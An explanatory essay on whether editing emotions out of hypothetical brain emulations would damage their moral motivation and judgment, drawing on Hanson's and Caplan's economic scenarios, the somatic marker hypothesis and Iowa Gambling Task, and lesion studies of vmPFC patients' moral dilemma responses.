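# Whether minds stripped of emotions keep moral motivation and sound judgment

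## Emulated workers and the proposal to edit their emotions

A brain emulation is a computer model of a particular person's brain, detailed enough to behave as that person would. Nobody has made one of a human being. Economists, philosophers and neuroscientists have discussed what would happen if someone did, and one recurring idea is that emulations would work for a living. An emulated worker would be software, so someone with access to the model could try to remove its fear, boredom or grief. The edit might raise the worker's output or spare it misery, but it might also damage its conscience or judgment, if those depend on the missing emotion. The evidence on how far they do comes from people with brain injuries, people on medication, people who have felt unusually little all their lives, and people who have trained themselves to feel differently.

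### Scanning, modelling and running a brain

To emulate a brain, technicians would preserve it, cut it into extremely thin slices and image them finely enough to trace every cell and connection. Modellers would supply equations for how each type of cell responds to signals. A computer would then run the network, joined to a real or virtual body. Interviewed by John Horgan in *When Simulations Replace Reality*, the economist Robin Hanson compared this to the emulator programs that let a new computer run old software. An engineer writing such a program copies how the old machine behaves and doesn't need to know how the software works. Hanson argued that for a brain, it would be enough to understand how each type of cell processes signals.

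That shortcut helps with running an emulation but not with editing one. An engineer could run a frightened emulation without understanding fear, but could hardly remove the fear without understanding it.

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) uses "emulation" only for a model that matches a brain's outputs by reproducing its internal causes at some chosen level of detail. A simulation only has to match the outputs. The report's example of a simulation is a language model trained on someone's diary, which could imitate the writer's style but would most likely make up an answer if asked about a childhood memory the diary left out. Only an emulation would give an edit something to act on, because it would include the process that made the writer afraid, while the diary model has only sentences about being afraid.

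Brain emulation has so far reached the scale of a fly. In September 2026 an international team published the complete wiring of a male fruit fly's brain and nerve cord, 166,700 neurons with 124 million connections, according to *World-first map of a male fly brain a win for neuroscience* from UKRI, Britain's public research funder. A wiring map alone does not reproduce behaviour. In March 2026 the company Eon Systems showed a virtual fly that walked to food, stopped to groom itself and ate, steered by a model of about 140,000 neurons. Some viewers took it for an uploaded animal, but the Carboncopies Foundation's *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* objected that the virtual body already contained routines for walking and grooming, which the brain model merely switched on.

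Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) acknowledges much of this and adds a limitation that matters more for emotion, which is that the model largely lacks internal state, learning and hormonal changes. A living fly responds differently to the same sugar when it is hungry, aroused or ready to mate, and those states are about as close as a fly comes to having moods. Zanichelli and colleagues find that brain models in general still mostly leave out neuromodulation, the chemical signalling that changes how whole circuits respond. An edit to emotions would probably have to act on neuromodulation.

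Emulating a human brain is much further off. The largest piece of human brain imaged finely enough to show its connections is about one cubic millimetre, or 0.00007% of the whole. Human checkers have fully corrected the tracing of only 104 of its roughly 16,000 neurons. The whole brain has about 86 billion neurons, according to Zanichelli and colleagues. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* puts a human emulation "likely a few decades away", while Hanson allows roughly a century.

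Stanford University plans to build a "digital twin" of the human brain, an AI model trained on some 14,000 hours of scans from about 100 people, according to The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026). Such scans cannot pick out single neurons, so despite its name the twin would presumably be a simulation in the sense above.

### An economy of copies

Hanson (2016), in *The Age of Em*, supposes that emulations ("ems") have become cheap and applies standard economics to the society that follows. An employer trains one em and copies it to fill as many jobs as there are, so skilled labour stops being scarce and wages collapse. By the time developers have scanned a thousand people who compete for jobs and have a thousand useful "tweaks" to their minds, almost all wages are within about a factor of four of the cost of renting the hardware. Ems work perhaps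 twelve hours of each day they experience, and most are temporary copies that end after a short task.

In Hanson's scenario, most wages go to copies of about a thousand people. He expects those people to be smart, gritty, conscientious, agreeable and non-neurotic, meaning not very prone to worry or low mood. Competition would therefore change the emotional make-up of the workforce before anyone edited workers' emotions. Hanson does not think this outcome is horrible. The workers are poor, but they need not suffer hunger, sickness or physical pain, and most of them find their lives good.

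Editing plays a small part in the scenario because, Hanson argues, brains remain too poorly understood for anyone to usefully reorganise an emulation "beyond a limited set of tweaks". A commenter on a 2016 Econlib review of the book called it almost ridiculous that people could emulate a whole brain and still not know how to suppress its self-awareness. Hanson replied that we know of no "self-awareness" part that one could cut out while leaving the rest working.

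The psychiatrist Scott Alexander, in his Slate Star Codex review of *The Age of Em*, gives a better reason to doubt that the ignorance would last. Brain research is slow because opening a living person's head is dangerous and the law forbids most of the experiments scientists might want to do there. Emulation removes the danger and, in a lightly regulated world, perhaps the legal obstacle too. Researchers could run a randomised trial on thousands of copies of one person and reload any copy that the experiment ruined.

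Hanson's limit seems right for the first years and doubtful after that. But researchers running a trial find only the effects they measure. If they measure tasks finished per hour, they will soon learn which tweaks raise that number, but not whether the tweaked copy would still report a dangerous fault that its employer wanted hidden.

In his Econlib review, the economist Bryan Caplan criticizes the scenario on different grounds. He argues that employers who could copy anyone would copy the most "robot-like" humans, humble workaholics with hardly any personal life who serve without complaint. Much of Hanson's detail about friendship, love and status would then be wrong, because Hanson bases it on how typical humans behave. In a follow-up post, Caplan predicted that a large majority of emulated workers would be "effectively slaves with little human personality". He argued that most people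 would feel little sympathy for software and that owners could select for docility. Owners could also find out what a worker was capable of by testing a few dozen copies under life-or-death incentives, he wrote, and then threaten every copy with horrible pain for falling short.

Hanson's book gives a partial answer. Wages are so close to the cost of hardware that owning a worker brings in little more than hiring one, and employers today almost never use pain, which suggests that it motivates skilled workers badly. Caplan has a good reply to the point about pain, which is that free workers would quit if employers used it, while slaves cannot. His argument about supervision is weaker. Peter McCluskey pointed out in a comment on the follow-up post that an owner who checked once a day on workers running at a thousand times human speed would be leaving them alone for years of their own time. Such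 an owner would need workers who behave decently when unsupervised.

### Two reasons to edit, and an alternative

The argument that such edits would raise output starts from a competitive market. In a passage that Alexander quotes, Hanson suggests that emulations might suppress sexual desire through tweaks with effects like those of castration, perhaps with an on-off switch, since sex takes time and attention and they do not need it to reproduce. Alexander expects this almost at once and worries more about two other edits. One would work like a stimulant confined to a few brain regions, so that a worker's mind could never wander from the task. The other would give the employer control of the worker's reward centres, the circuits behind pleasure and wanting. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had raised the general fear earlier, in *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), that competition among uploaded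 minds might eliminate play, humour and love if those did not help them compete.

The other motive is to relieve suffering. Its best-known advocate is the philosopher David Pearce, whose *The Hedonistic Imperative* (1995) calls for using biotechnology to abolish suffering in all sentient life. Pearce writes mainly about living bodies. Under this proposal, creatures would still feel better or worse as things went well or badly, but always within a range above misery. An editor who cared about an emulated worker's welfare might similarly shift the range of its emotions rather than delete them.

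Different motives for editing emulations' emotions can lead to different choices. An owner of the kind Caplan describes rules by threats and would want to leave fear in. An employer who wants output has no reason to object to a miserable worker who performs. Caplan believes that emulations feel nothing, and compares their pain to that of paper in a shredder. If he is right, relieving suffering is no reason to edit them.

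Editing fear, boredom or grief would extend these cases. Alexander's stimulant comes close to an edit against boredom, but the edits remain hypothetical. No one has a human emulation to change, and Hanson assumes that people would not understand the brain well enough to say in advance which circuits to alter.

Caplan's docile workaholics need no edit, because an employer can copy people who are already like that. Their calm or obedience developed along with the rest of their character, and the employer can inspect their track record. Removing an emotion such as fear produces a mind that has never existed before, with habits that formed around an emotion it no longer has. But an employer who only chooses whom to copy is limited to the kinds of people who exist. Studying someone who has been placid from birth would teach the employer a lot about copying placid people and rather little about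 what would happen to an anxious surgeon whose anxiety vanished overnight.

### What could go wrong

Suppose an emulated accountant discovers that the firm is underpaying its pensioners. Moral judgment is concluding that this is wrong. Moral motivation is what gets the accountant to act on that conclusion, even at the risk of deletion. Sound judgment is choosing well by one's own goals, which here includes seeing which manager can be trusted, weighing the risk, and noticing when one approach fails and trying another.

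An edit might damage one of these capacities and leave the others intact. The accountant might judge the fraud wrong but feel no urge to act, or care a great deal but confide in the person who arranged it. Experiments also tend to measure one capacity at a time. Questionnaires about sacrificial dilemmas, hypothetical choices in which harming one person would save several, record people's verdicts but reveal little about what they would do if they had something to lose. Games with real money come closer to measuring motivation. Gambling tasks test how well people learn from wins and losses, and a callous person might do very well on them.

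Employers would soon notice the damage to judgment, because it shows up in the work. Weaker moral motivation may not show for a long time, and in the accountant's firm it would look like an improvement. It would also undercut one of the main arguments for building emulations. The Foresight Institute's *2023 Whole Brain Emulation Workshop* (2023) set out the hope that software would be "human-aligned", meaning that it would share human values, simply because it was modelled directly on human brains. That hope depends on the copy being faithful, so it does not obviously extend to one that somebody has since adjusted for productivity.

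### What injured, medicated and unusual brains can show

Evidence from adults with brain injuries has shaped this subject the most. If people who lose one brain region to a stroke, tumour or operation fail at a task that people with damage elsewhere can do, the lost region probably contributes to that task. Scans of healthy people cannot establish this, because a region may be active during a decision without contributing to it. Adult patients also resemble edited emulations in an important way, because they learned right from wrong with intact brains, as would any adult whom a company scanned to make an emulation.

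Cases of brain injury in infancy are evidence about whether people need an emotion to acquire moral knowledge. That question matters less right after an edit than later, when the emulation has to keep learning without the emotion.

Drugs offer the cleanest comparisons because researchers can randomly assign people to a pill or a placebo, test the same person in both states, and let the effect wear off. Alexander expects many tweaks to amount to psychiatric drugs in software, so drug trials may be the best available preview of early edits. But a pill reaches every brain region with the right receptors, and many experiments follow a single dose for only a few hours. Months of altered feeling could have entirely different effects.

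Evidence from people with lifelong traits is relevant to an employer who chooses which people to copy. Psychopathy is a lasting pattern of callousness, shallow emotion and disregard for others; alexithymia is difficulty in identifying and describing one's own feelings. People with either trait have had decades to compensate for it and also differ from others in genes and upbringing, so comparing them with other people cannot isolate the effect of the missing emotion. Training studies, such as those on compassion exercises, test whether practice can redirect a feeling without removing it. Their participants are usually volunteers who hope to improve, which can bias the results.

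A lesion is still a poor substitute for an edit. Damage confined to one small region on both sides of the brain is rare, so a study may include only a handful of patients, and one unusual person can shift the average. Finding no deficit in so small a group is even weaker evidence. Researchers also seldom have tests from before the injury, so they have to guess what the patient was like. Emulations would remove this last problem, because researchers could compare the edited copy with the unedited one.

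The other two difficulties may bias the results of lesion studies in opposite directions. Strokes and tumours destroy neighbouring tissue and cut fibres that only pass through the area, and even a lesion confined to one region removes all of that region's functions. The ventromedial prefrontal cortex, the lower middle part of the frontal lobes, helps to assign value to options of all sorts, so losing it is a much bigger loss than losing, say, guilt. Lesion studies may therefore exaggerate the harm that a precise edit would do. But brains also reorganise after injury, and many patients are tested years later, by which time they may have learned to rely on rules and habits. An emulation that went back to work an hour after its edit would have had no such time to adapt, so the same studies may understate the harm in that case.

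Nobody knows which bias is larger, and the answer probably differs between emotions. If the brain builds emotions from shared components, as some theories hold, it may be impossible to edit one without changing others.

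## Whether bodily feelings guide good decisions

In 1848 an explosion drove an iron rod through the skull of Phineas Gage, an American railway foreman, and destroyed part of his frontal lobes. He survived. In the usual account, which Dunn, Dalgleish and Lawrence (2006) retell in their critical review *The somatic marker hypothesis*, his intelligence seemed unharmed, but he could no longer hold a job, he took risks with money, and his family relations broke down. Some scholars dispute this account, and nobody gave Gage the tests that a modern patient would get.

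The patient known as EVR is a better case. He was a prudent, responsible man of 35 when surgeons removed a brain tumour, an operation that destroyed his ventromedial prefrontal cortex (vmPFC) on both sides. *Human lesion studies of ventromedial prefrontal cortex* (Schneider and Koenigs, 2017) reports that he then lost his job because he had become unreliable and disorganised. He started an ill-advised business and went bankrupt. His long marriage ended, he had a brief relationship with a disreputable partner, and he had to move in with his parents. Yet he scored normally or better on almost every standard test of language, intelligence and attention, and he still knew how people ought to behave. An employer who checked an edited emulation with the usual intelligence tests would miss an impairment like his.

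Patients like him do worse on less structured tests. Schneider and Koenigs describe experiments in which vmPFC patients took longer than healthy people to search for an apartment and found fewer suitable ones. Other vmPFC patients came up with fewer workable ideas for dealing with an angry friend at a party or a restaurant bill they couldn't pay. Their moral judgments are also unusual, but the question here is why they manage their own affairs so badly.

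### Damasio's hypothesis

The neurologist Antonio Damasio, whose group at the University of Iowa studied EVR, noticed that these patients had lost some of their emotions as well as their good sense. They showed very little skin conductance response to emotional pictures. This response is a brief rise in how well the skin conducts electricity, caused by sweat, and researchers use it to measure bodily arousal. Damasio proposed that the missing emotion caused the bad decisions. He described this idea in the book *Descartes' Error* (1994) and again in *The somatic marker hypothesis and the possible functions of the prefrontal cortex* (1996).

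Suppose a woman lends money to a charming acquaintance who never repays it. The loss makes her stomach tighten and her heart speed up, and her vmPFC links that bodily state to the kind of situation that led to it. When another charming acquaintance asks for a loan, her vmPFC sets off the same state again, before anything has gone wrong. Damasio calls this reactivated state a somatic marker, from the Greek word for body. An unpleasant marker acts as an "alarm bell" and a pleasant one as a "beacon of incentive". Whether or not she notices the feeling, markers narrow her options early, so she only has to think carefully about the few that remain.

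According to Damasio, the brain regions that normally register the state of her body can simulate the tightening in her stomach the second time, without it happening. This is faster, and he calls it the "as-if loop". An emulated worker with a crude virtual body could presumably still have this loop.

Someone without somatic markers would have to work out the costs and benefits of every option. Dunn and colleagues explain that when the facts are too uncertain for this, the hypothesis predicts that the person will either dither endlessly or make choices that anyone else would reject at once. EVR's business and his second relationship fit this prediction well, but they would also fit almost any account in which he had become a bad judge of prospects.

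### The Iowa Gambling Task

Damasio's group needed a test that EVR would fail. They built a card game with four decks and gave each player $2,000 in play money. Every card wins something, and some cards also carry a penalty. Chiu, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Reanalyzing the Maia and McClelland (2004) Empirical Data*, list the payoffs for the first ten cards of each deck:

| Deck | Win on every card | Penalties in ten cards | Net result of ten cards |
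|---|---|---|---|
| A (bad) | $100 | five, from $150 to $350 | lose $250 |
| B (bad) | $100 | one of $1,250 | lose $250 |
| C (good) | $50 | five of $50 | gain $250 |
| D (good) | $50 | one of $250 | gain $250 |

Ten cards from a bad deck bring in $1,000 but cost $1,250. Ten from a good deck bring in $500 and cost $250. The experimenter doesn't tell players these amounts or that the game stops after 100 cards, only that some decks are worse than others and that they should avoid the worst.

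The Iowa researchers first tried the game on six patients whose damage included the vmPFC and on 44 healthy people. The healthy players gradually came to prefer the good decks, while the patients kept preferring the bad ones. EVR played several times and never improved. In a second experiment, the researchers measured the skin conductance of seven patients and a healthy comparison group during the game. Everyone sweated a little after winning or losing. After a while the healthy players also began to sweat in the seconds before they picked a card, especially from a bad deck. The patients never developed this anticipatory response.

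In *Different contributions of the human amygdala and ventromedial prefrontal cortex to decision-making*, Bechara, Damasio and colleagues (1999) tested people who had lost the amygdala on both sides. The amygdala is a small structure in each temporal lobe that helps people learn about threats. These patients also failed the game and showed no anticipatory response. Unlike the vmPFC patients, they did not sweat after winning or losing, or learn to sweat at an image paired with a loud, unpleasant noise. The results fit the idea that the amygdala attaches emotion to an outcome as it happens and the vmPFC brings that emotion back when a similar choice arises.

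In a further experiment, which made the hypothesis famous, researchers interrupted ten healthy players and six vmPFC patients every ten cards to ask what they thought was going on. Healthy players began to sweat when about to make bad choices, and began to avoid them, before they could explain what was wrong with the decks. About 30% of them never could explain it, yet played well. Half of the patients worked out which decks were bad but still chose badly. On this evidence, people seem to need feelings to act on what they know.

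### What players know

That inference depends on the healthy players not having known which decks were better. Maia and McClelland (2004), in *A reexamination of the evidence for the somatic marker hypothesis*, suspected that the Iowa group's questions had been too vague to show whether they knew. They asked 20 students more specific questions after the twentieth card and then every ten cards. The students rated each deck, estimated what it would pay, and named the deck they would choose if they could keep only one. Another 20 students got the original questions.

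Maia and McClelland also redefined a good choice as a card from one of the two decks that had so far paid that player best. This is fair because the $100 decks are ahead early in the game, when nobody can know that they will turn bad. At every interruption, most students could identify one of the better decks. They reported the good strategy more reliably than they followed it, and those who chose well could nearly always justify their choice. Their play can therefore be explained without an unconscious bodily signal.

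Bechara, Damasio and colleagues, in *The Iowa Gambling Task and the somatic marker hypothesis* (2005), replied that their theory had always been about emotional signals, whether people were conscious of them or not. They argued that if conscious knowledge caused the sweating, the patients who knew which decks were bad but chose them anyway should have sweated, and they did not. Dunn and colleagues seem right to call this reply something of a retreat, since the Iowa group's earlier papers had emphasised signals that work before knowledge does. But the patients' behaviour still needs an explanation, and it is the most worrying result in this literature for anyone thinking of editing a mind. An emulated analyst with the same deficit might explain clearly why an investment is bad and then make it anyway.

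Maia and McClelland suggested that healthy players who pass over the best deck may just be exploring or taking a risk. Whatever the reason, healthy players are not very good at the game. Chiu and colleagues reanalyzed the data from those 40 students and found that they had taken 22 to 27 cards on average from deck B but only about 14 from deck A, though the two decks lose the same amount of money. People seem to like deck B because it wins nine times out of ten. Latibeaudiere, Butler and Owens (2025), in *Decision-making and performance in the Iowa Gambling Task*, cite a literature review in which players chose deck B as often as deck D, a good one, in 13 of 17 studies. The Iowa group itself found that about a fifth of healthy adults prefer the bad decks overall. Most of these people have presumably not ruined their careers and marriages, so what the game measures is only loosely connected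 to what went wrong for EVR.

### What the sweating means

Even if anticipatory sweating reliably comes before bad choices, it may not be a warning. The bad decks in the original game also have the largest wins and losses, so players might sweat because the stakes are high. Dunn and colleagues describe an experiment by Tomb and colleagues that gave the good decks the bigger stakes instead. Players still learned to prefer the good decks, but now they sweated more before choosing from them. Damasio's group answered that markers can signal good prospects as well as bad ones, which is consistent with the theory but makes the theory much harder to disprove.

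In another study that Dunn and colleagues review, Crone and colleagues split 96 students into good, moderate and poor players of a similar game. Only the good players sweated more before bad choices, but the moderate players also learned the game.

Most of this work also has a statistical weakness, which Duplessis-Marcotte, Caron and Marin (2025) set out to fix in *Unlocking new insights into the somatic marker hypothesis with multilevel logistic models*. Researchers usually average each player's skin responses over the whole game and test whether players who sweat more play better. But an average can't show whether a surge before a particular card affected the choice of that card, which is what Damasio's hypothesis is about. Players who sweat more overall may be paying more attention.

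Duplessis-Marcotte and colleagues reanalysed 4,900 choices by 49 healthy players. Their model separated each player's average sweating response from the card-by-card variation around it. When a player's response before a card was one standard deviation above that player's own average, the odds that the card would come from a bad deck were 14% higher. The effect appeared mostly in the first 30 cards. Players' average sweating made no clear difference.

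So sweating more at the moment of choice was, if anything, associated with picking the risky deck. Duplessis-Marcotte and colleagues suggest that sweating might at first only reflect risk, and begin to steer players away from it once they have formed an intuition about the decks. There were signs of such a change over the game, but it was not statistically significant. The effect is also small. Together, sweating and the number of cards already played accounted for about 3% of the variation in choices.

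### People whose bodies send weaker signals

A more direct test is to study the decisions of people whose brains receive less feedback from the body. In pure autonomic failure, the nerves that control functions such as heart rate and sweating degenerate. Dunn and colleagues report that six people with this condition played the Iowa game better than a healthy comparison group. People with spinal cords severed at the neck played as well as other people. In contrast, 20 people with nerve damage that reduces feedback from the body did slightly worse than healthy players, though the researchers had published that result only in conference abstracts.

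Defenders of the hypothesis can say that these people still had other channels, such as hormones or the facial muscles, and that years of illness may have taught their brains to use the as-if loop instead. They may be right, but brain scans of people with the autonomic condition show shrinkage in some of the regions that would run the loop, which weakens the as-if defence for those patients. Dunn and colleagues complain that it seems virtually impossible to find a person who has lost every bodily channel and the as-if loop at once, and so to prove the theory wrong.

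The discussion of Damasio in *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* also shows an oddity in the proposed sequence. The body reacts only after the brain has evaluated what happened, so it's not obvious what the brain would gain by sending that evaluation to the heart and stomach and reading it back before deciding what to do.

The philosopher Giovanna Colombetti thinks part of the trouble is that researchers have been arguing about two hypotheses under one name. *The Somatic Marker Hypotheses* (Colombetti 2008) separates the claim that bodily states underlie preferences in general, so that nobody could decide anything without them, from the narrower claim that they help people anticipate the long-term results of their options. In Colombetti's view, the evidence does not adequately support either claim. The Iowa game is a poor test of the narrower claim, and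 the other is so broad that it is unclear what could refute it.

If every preference rests on a bodily state, then muting an emulated worker's bodily feelings would leave it unable to make even simple choices. If bodily states only help with foresight, the worker would manage day to day but plan badly for the years ahead, much as EVR did. Patients with autonomic failure had no trouble making choices, which is strong evidence against the first, broader claim, at least as it concerns signals from the body itself.

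### Changing one's mind

The order of cards in deck B could explain the patients' failure more simply. A player who starts there is $800 ahead after eight cards, and the ninth costs $1,250. To do well, players have to learn that the deck is good and then give it up when it stops paying, which psychologists call reversal learning.

Fellows and Farah (2005), in *Different Underlying Impairments in Decision-making Following Ventromedial and Dorsolateral Frontal Lobe Damage*, describe the Iowa game as one that requires players to overcome an early attraction to the high-paying decks. They had already found that people with vmPFC damage learn normally which option pays, but have trouble switching when the payoffs swap. So they rearranged the cards to remove the bad decks' early advantage. The patients then played as well as healthy people, according to Dunn and colleagues, so they could learn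 from losses when they didn't have to give up a deck they had come to prefer.

The Iowa group answered this as well. In their 2005 reply, Bechara and colleagues argued that giving up a rewarded habit requires some kind of "stop" signal, and that this signal is itself a somatic marker. This might be true, but it mostly renames the thing that needed explaining. Dunn and colleagues also point to evidence that reversal learning survives damage to the amygdala, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that an emotional signal drives it.

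Two of the Iowa group's other points are stronger. Many vmPFC patients do very well on the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, in which the rule for sorting cards changes without notice, so they have no general inability to switch. The patients also leave a bad deck after a loss, as healthy players do, but they go back sooner and more often. Mathematical models of their choices suggest that they give too much weight to the latest result and too little to everything before it.

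The Iowa group had also tried a version of the game in which the good decks carried heavy immediate penalties and even larger rewards. The patients did badly there too, so attraction to big wins can't fully explain their failure. Fellows and Farah's result still greatly weakens the case for somatic markers, because it means that the order of the cards in the standard game can produce the patients' failure.

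### Keeping track of what things are worth

Most of these findings make more sense if the vmPFC estimates how good each option is and updates that estimate, a learned value, as results come in. A person may feel this value as a pang or a pull, but the explanation doesn't require this.

Schneider and Koenigs review a range of studies that point this way. The largest mapped the injuries of 344 brain-damaged patients against their test scores. Poor performance on the Iowa game was associated mainly with vmPFC damage, while poor planning and attention were associated with damage elsewhere in the frontal lobes. Patients with vmPFC damage are also inconsistent in simple preferences between foods, colours or famous people. After choosing X over Y and Y over Z, they often don't choose X over Z. In one experiment they kept choosing a food after they had eaten their fill of it, though few people need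 a racing heart to stop eating when they are full.

The evidence conflicts on whether the patients' feelings are missing. Some studies found muted negative emotion and little regret after a losing gamble. Others found that the patients responded normally when experimenters put them in a good or bad mood, and that they were gloomier than average in daily life. Schneider and Koenigs think the location of the damage may explain part of the conflict, since the patients who felt little regret had injuries that reached into the neighbouring lateral orbitofrontal cortex. Dunn and colleagues describe a patient, RMB, with damage to the inner part of the left frontal lobe, who reported normal feelings about emotional pictures and had normal bodily reactions to them, but still failed the Iowa game. One patient proves little, but the case is hard to explain if bad decisions come from missing emotion.

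### Patience, and other people's impatience

The Iowa group summed up the vmPFC deficit as "myopia for the future". Economists measure this more directly by offering people a choice between a smaller sum now and a larger one later. In *Dorsomedial and ventromedial prefrontal cortex lesions differentially impact social influence*, Su, Garvert and colleagues (2025) gave this choice to 33 people with damage to the medial prefrontal cortex, 71 healthy people and 17 people with brain damage elsewhere. The medial prefrontal cortex is the inner surface of the frontal lobes, and the vmPFC is its lower part. The group of 33 is very large for such a rare injury, as earlier lesion studies of patience had fewer than ten patients each.

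People with medial prefrontal damage were less patient than healthy people, but so were people with damage elsewhere, by about the same amount. Impatience may therefore come from brain injury in general, or from something that accompanies it. When Su and colleagues looked for the location that mattered most within the medial prefrontal group, nothing passed their statistical threshold. A looser, exploratory search picked out small spots in the vmPFC and in the ventral striatum, a deeper region involved in reward. Some smaller studies have also tied vmPFC damage to impatience, though one found no effect, so the link is plausible but not firm.

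In the second half of the experiment, which gave a clearer result, participants learned to predict the choices of two computer-simulated people, one more impatient than themselves and one more patient. They then made their own choices again. The medial prefrontal patients shifted further towards the impatient person's preferences than healthy people did, but no further towards the patient person's. They were also easier to influence overall than people with damage elsewhere. Su and colleagues traced the greater shift towards impatience to the upper part of the region, outside the vmPFC.

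The patients had learned the other people's preferences reasonably well, predicting about 80% of their choices. They did not report feeling more like the impatient person, but they had come to want their money sooner. A worker with this problem would pass a test taken alone and then pick up a hasty manager's habits. Neither the Iowa game nor an ordinary intelligence test would detect this failure of judgment, and the experiment gives no evidence that a missing bodily feeling caused it.

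### How much has to be felt

We can be fairly confident that sensations from the heart, gut and skin contribute little, if anything, to sound judgment. People with badly disrupted bodily feedback decide about as well as others, and many healthy players learn the Iowa Gambling Task without anticipatory sweating. In the best recent analysis, the sweating came before slightly worse choices.

Learned value matters much more than bodily feelings. Patients with vmPFC damage seem to have trouble keeping learned values stable and up to date, and they do badly at nearly everything that lacks a clear right answer. One such patient, EVR, could say what a sensible person would do, but this knowledge helped him very little.

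Nobody has managed to test the intermediate possibility that a value must take the form of an emotion somewhere in the brain, with or without a bodily response, before it can move anyone to act. The best evidence for it comes from the patients who knew which decks were bad and chose them anyway. But we would expect the same choices if their stored values were out of date and no longer matched what they could put into words. Lesion studies can't separate these explanations because injury to the vmPFC damages both valuation and emotional response. An emulation might, if someone could weaken the emotional response without affecting learning.

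Feelings can also harm decisions. Dunn and colleagues mention an investment game in which vmPFC patients did better than healthy players because their latest wins and losses affected them less. A careful edit to an emulated mind might capture some of that benefit. Removing the pounding heart from an emulated surgeon's fear would probably leave the surgeon's judgment mostly intact. Weakening the effect of a bad outcome on the surgeon's next decision would be much more dangerous. A productivity-minded employer could easily mistake one edit for the other, because both would produce a calmer surgeon. To tell them apart, the employer would have to watch the surgeon use a familiar technique that had slowly begun to fail.

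## Moral judgment and helping after ventromedial prefrontal damage

Whether patients like EVR treat other people decently is a separate question from how well they manage their own affairs. Most researchers have studied it by asking people with vmPFC damage about imaginary moral dilemmas. A few have given patients the chance to make a sacrifice to help someone.

### Fifty scenarios

*Damage to the prefrontal cortex increases utilitarian moral judgements* (Koenigs, Young and colleagues, 2007) reported how six patients who had suffered damage to both sides of the vmPFC as adults responded to 50 short scenarios. Their intelligence was mostly normal, but a psychologist who did not know the study's hypotheses rated five of them as severely lacking in empathy, embarrassment and guilt. Two comparison groups of twelve, one healthy and one with damage elsewhere in the brain, responded to the same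 scenarios.

Eighteen of the scenarios were not moral, such as deciding whether to steer a turnip harvester towards the bigger crop. Another eleven were moral but fairly impersonal, such as deciding whether to keep the cash from a lost wallet. The remaining 21 mostly involved harming someone directly. In eight of these, which Koenigs and colleagues called low-conflict, virtually everyone in the comparison groups rejected the proposed action. In one, a driver could leave a bleeding man at the roadside to keep blood off the car's leather seats. In the other thirteen, called high-conflict, people in the comparison groups disagreed, usually because the harm would save lives. In one, a submarine captain could shoot a fatally injured crewman so that the oxygen would last for everyone else.

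The patients answered the turnip and wallet questions like everyone else, and they refused every low-conflict harm. In the high-conflict dilemmas, their odds of approving a sacrifice were 4.70 times those of the healthy group and 5.38 times those of the group with other brain damage. If a healthy person had an even chance of saying yes, an odds ratio of 4.70 would put a patient's chance at about 82%. The patients approved more often in all thirteen dilemmas, but with only six patients, the difference from the healthy group was barely statistically significant. In *Harming Kin to Save Strangers*, Thomas, Croft and Tranel again found abnormally utilitarian answers in dilemmas about sacrificing a relative. They suggest that normal judgment in such cases depends on anticipating guilt or remorse.

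A loss of horror at killing does not seem to explain the patients' answers, because healthy raters had found the low-conflict scenarios just as upsetting as the high-conflict ones. If horror is what stops people from abandoning a man at the roadside, the patients should have approved of abandoning him. Koenigs and colleagues propose that the patients relied on rules they still knew, such as not harming people and saving as many as possible. When both rules lead to the same answer, the patients answer as healthy people do. This explains the low-conflict results well, but it is not clear why the patients usually favoured saving more people when the rules conflicted, since they also knew that killing is wrong.

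### Emotion against arithmetic

The psychologist Joshua Greene had already proposed a dual-process theory of moral judgment, and the patients seemed to confirm it. In Greene's theory, the thought of killing someone with one's own hands triggers a quick emotional rejection, while slower reasoning counts the lives saved. When the two conflict, people hesitate, and those who approve the sacrifice have used reasoning to override the rejection. Brain scans of healthy people fit the theory. According to *Cold or calculating?*, researchers had linked utilitarian answers to greater activity in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, an outer part of the frontal lobes that people use for deliberate reasoning. On this theory, vmPFC damage removes the emotional rejection but leaves the ability to count lives intact.

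But patients with vmPFC damage can be very emotional about money. In the Ultimatum Game, one player proposes how to split a sum and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. These patients rejected more unfair offers than healthy people did, whereas someone with weak emotions who could do the arithmetic would accept any offer above zero.

The neuroscientists Jorge Moll and Ricardo de Oliveira-Souza used this conflict to object to Greene. They argued that the injury removes one family of feelings, including guilt and compassion, but spares others, such as anger. These feelings already combine thought with emotion, so it makes little sense to describe the injury as disabling emotion and leaving reason unopposed. On their account, the patients approve the captain's shot because the crewman matters less to them, and they reject a stingy offer because they can still resent it.

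Koenigs and colleagues attribute the dilemma answers to weakened social emotion and the rejected offers to poorly controlled frustration. But Moretto, Sellitto and di Pellegrino (2013), in *Investment and repayment in a trust game after ventromedial prefrontal damage*, mention work in which patients turned down more unfair offers when the money was an abstract sum to be paid later. That sounds more like indifference to a distant reward than resentment. The review *The role of social cognition in decision making* also points out that players of the Ultimatum Game won or lost real money, while answers to the submarine dilemma had no consequences.

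Greene's view has since changed. Hu and Jiang (2014), in *An emotion regulation role of ventromedial prefrontal cortex in moral judgment*, describe a later proposal by Amitai Shenhav and Greene that the vmPFC integrates considerations into an overall judgment. This is easier to reconcile with the gambling studies, where the region seemed to track the value of options. Hu and Jiang add that the region's precise function remains unsettled.

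The dispute matters to anyone planning to edit an emulation. If Greene's original theory were right, weakening the aversion to harm might produce a worker who calmly does the most good. If Moll and de Oliveira-Souza are right, it would produce one who cares less about people but gives the same answer as the first worker in the submarine dilemma.

### What a yes can mean

The wording of the scenarios adds to the ambiguity. Koenigs and colleagues ended each one with a question of the form "Would you … in order to …?", which asks people to predict their own behaviour rather than judge whether the act is right. A patient who says yes may be judging the act to be right or only predicting what they would do.

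Gawronski and Ng (2024), in *Beyond Trolleyology*, identify two problems with sacrificial dilemmas besides their being far-fetched. First, approving the sacrifice always means rejecting the rule against killing, so approval can come from strong concern for the many or weak concern about the rule. People high in psychopathy also tend to approve, and few psychologists would attribute this to concern for the many. Second, the utilitarian answer usually requires acting while the other requires doing nothing, so someone who dislikes intervening will seem to be following the rule.

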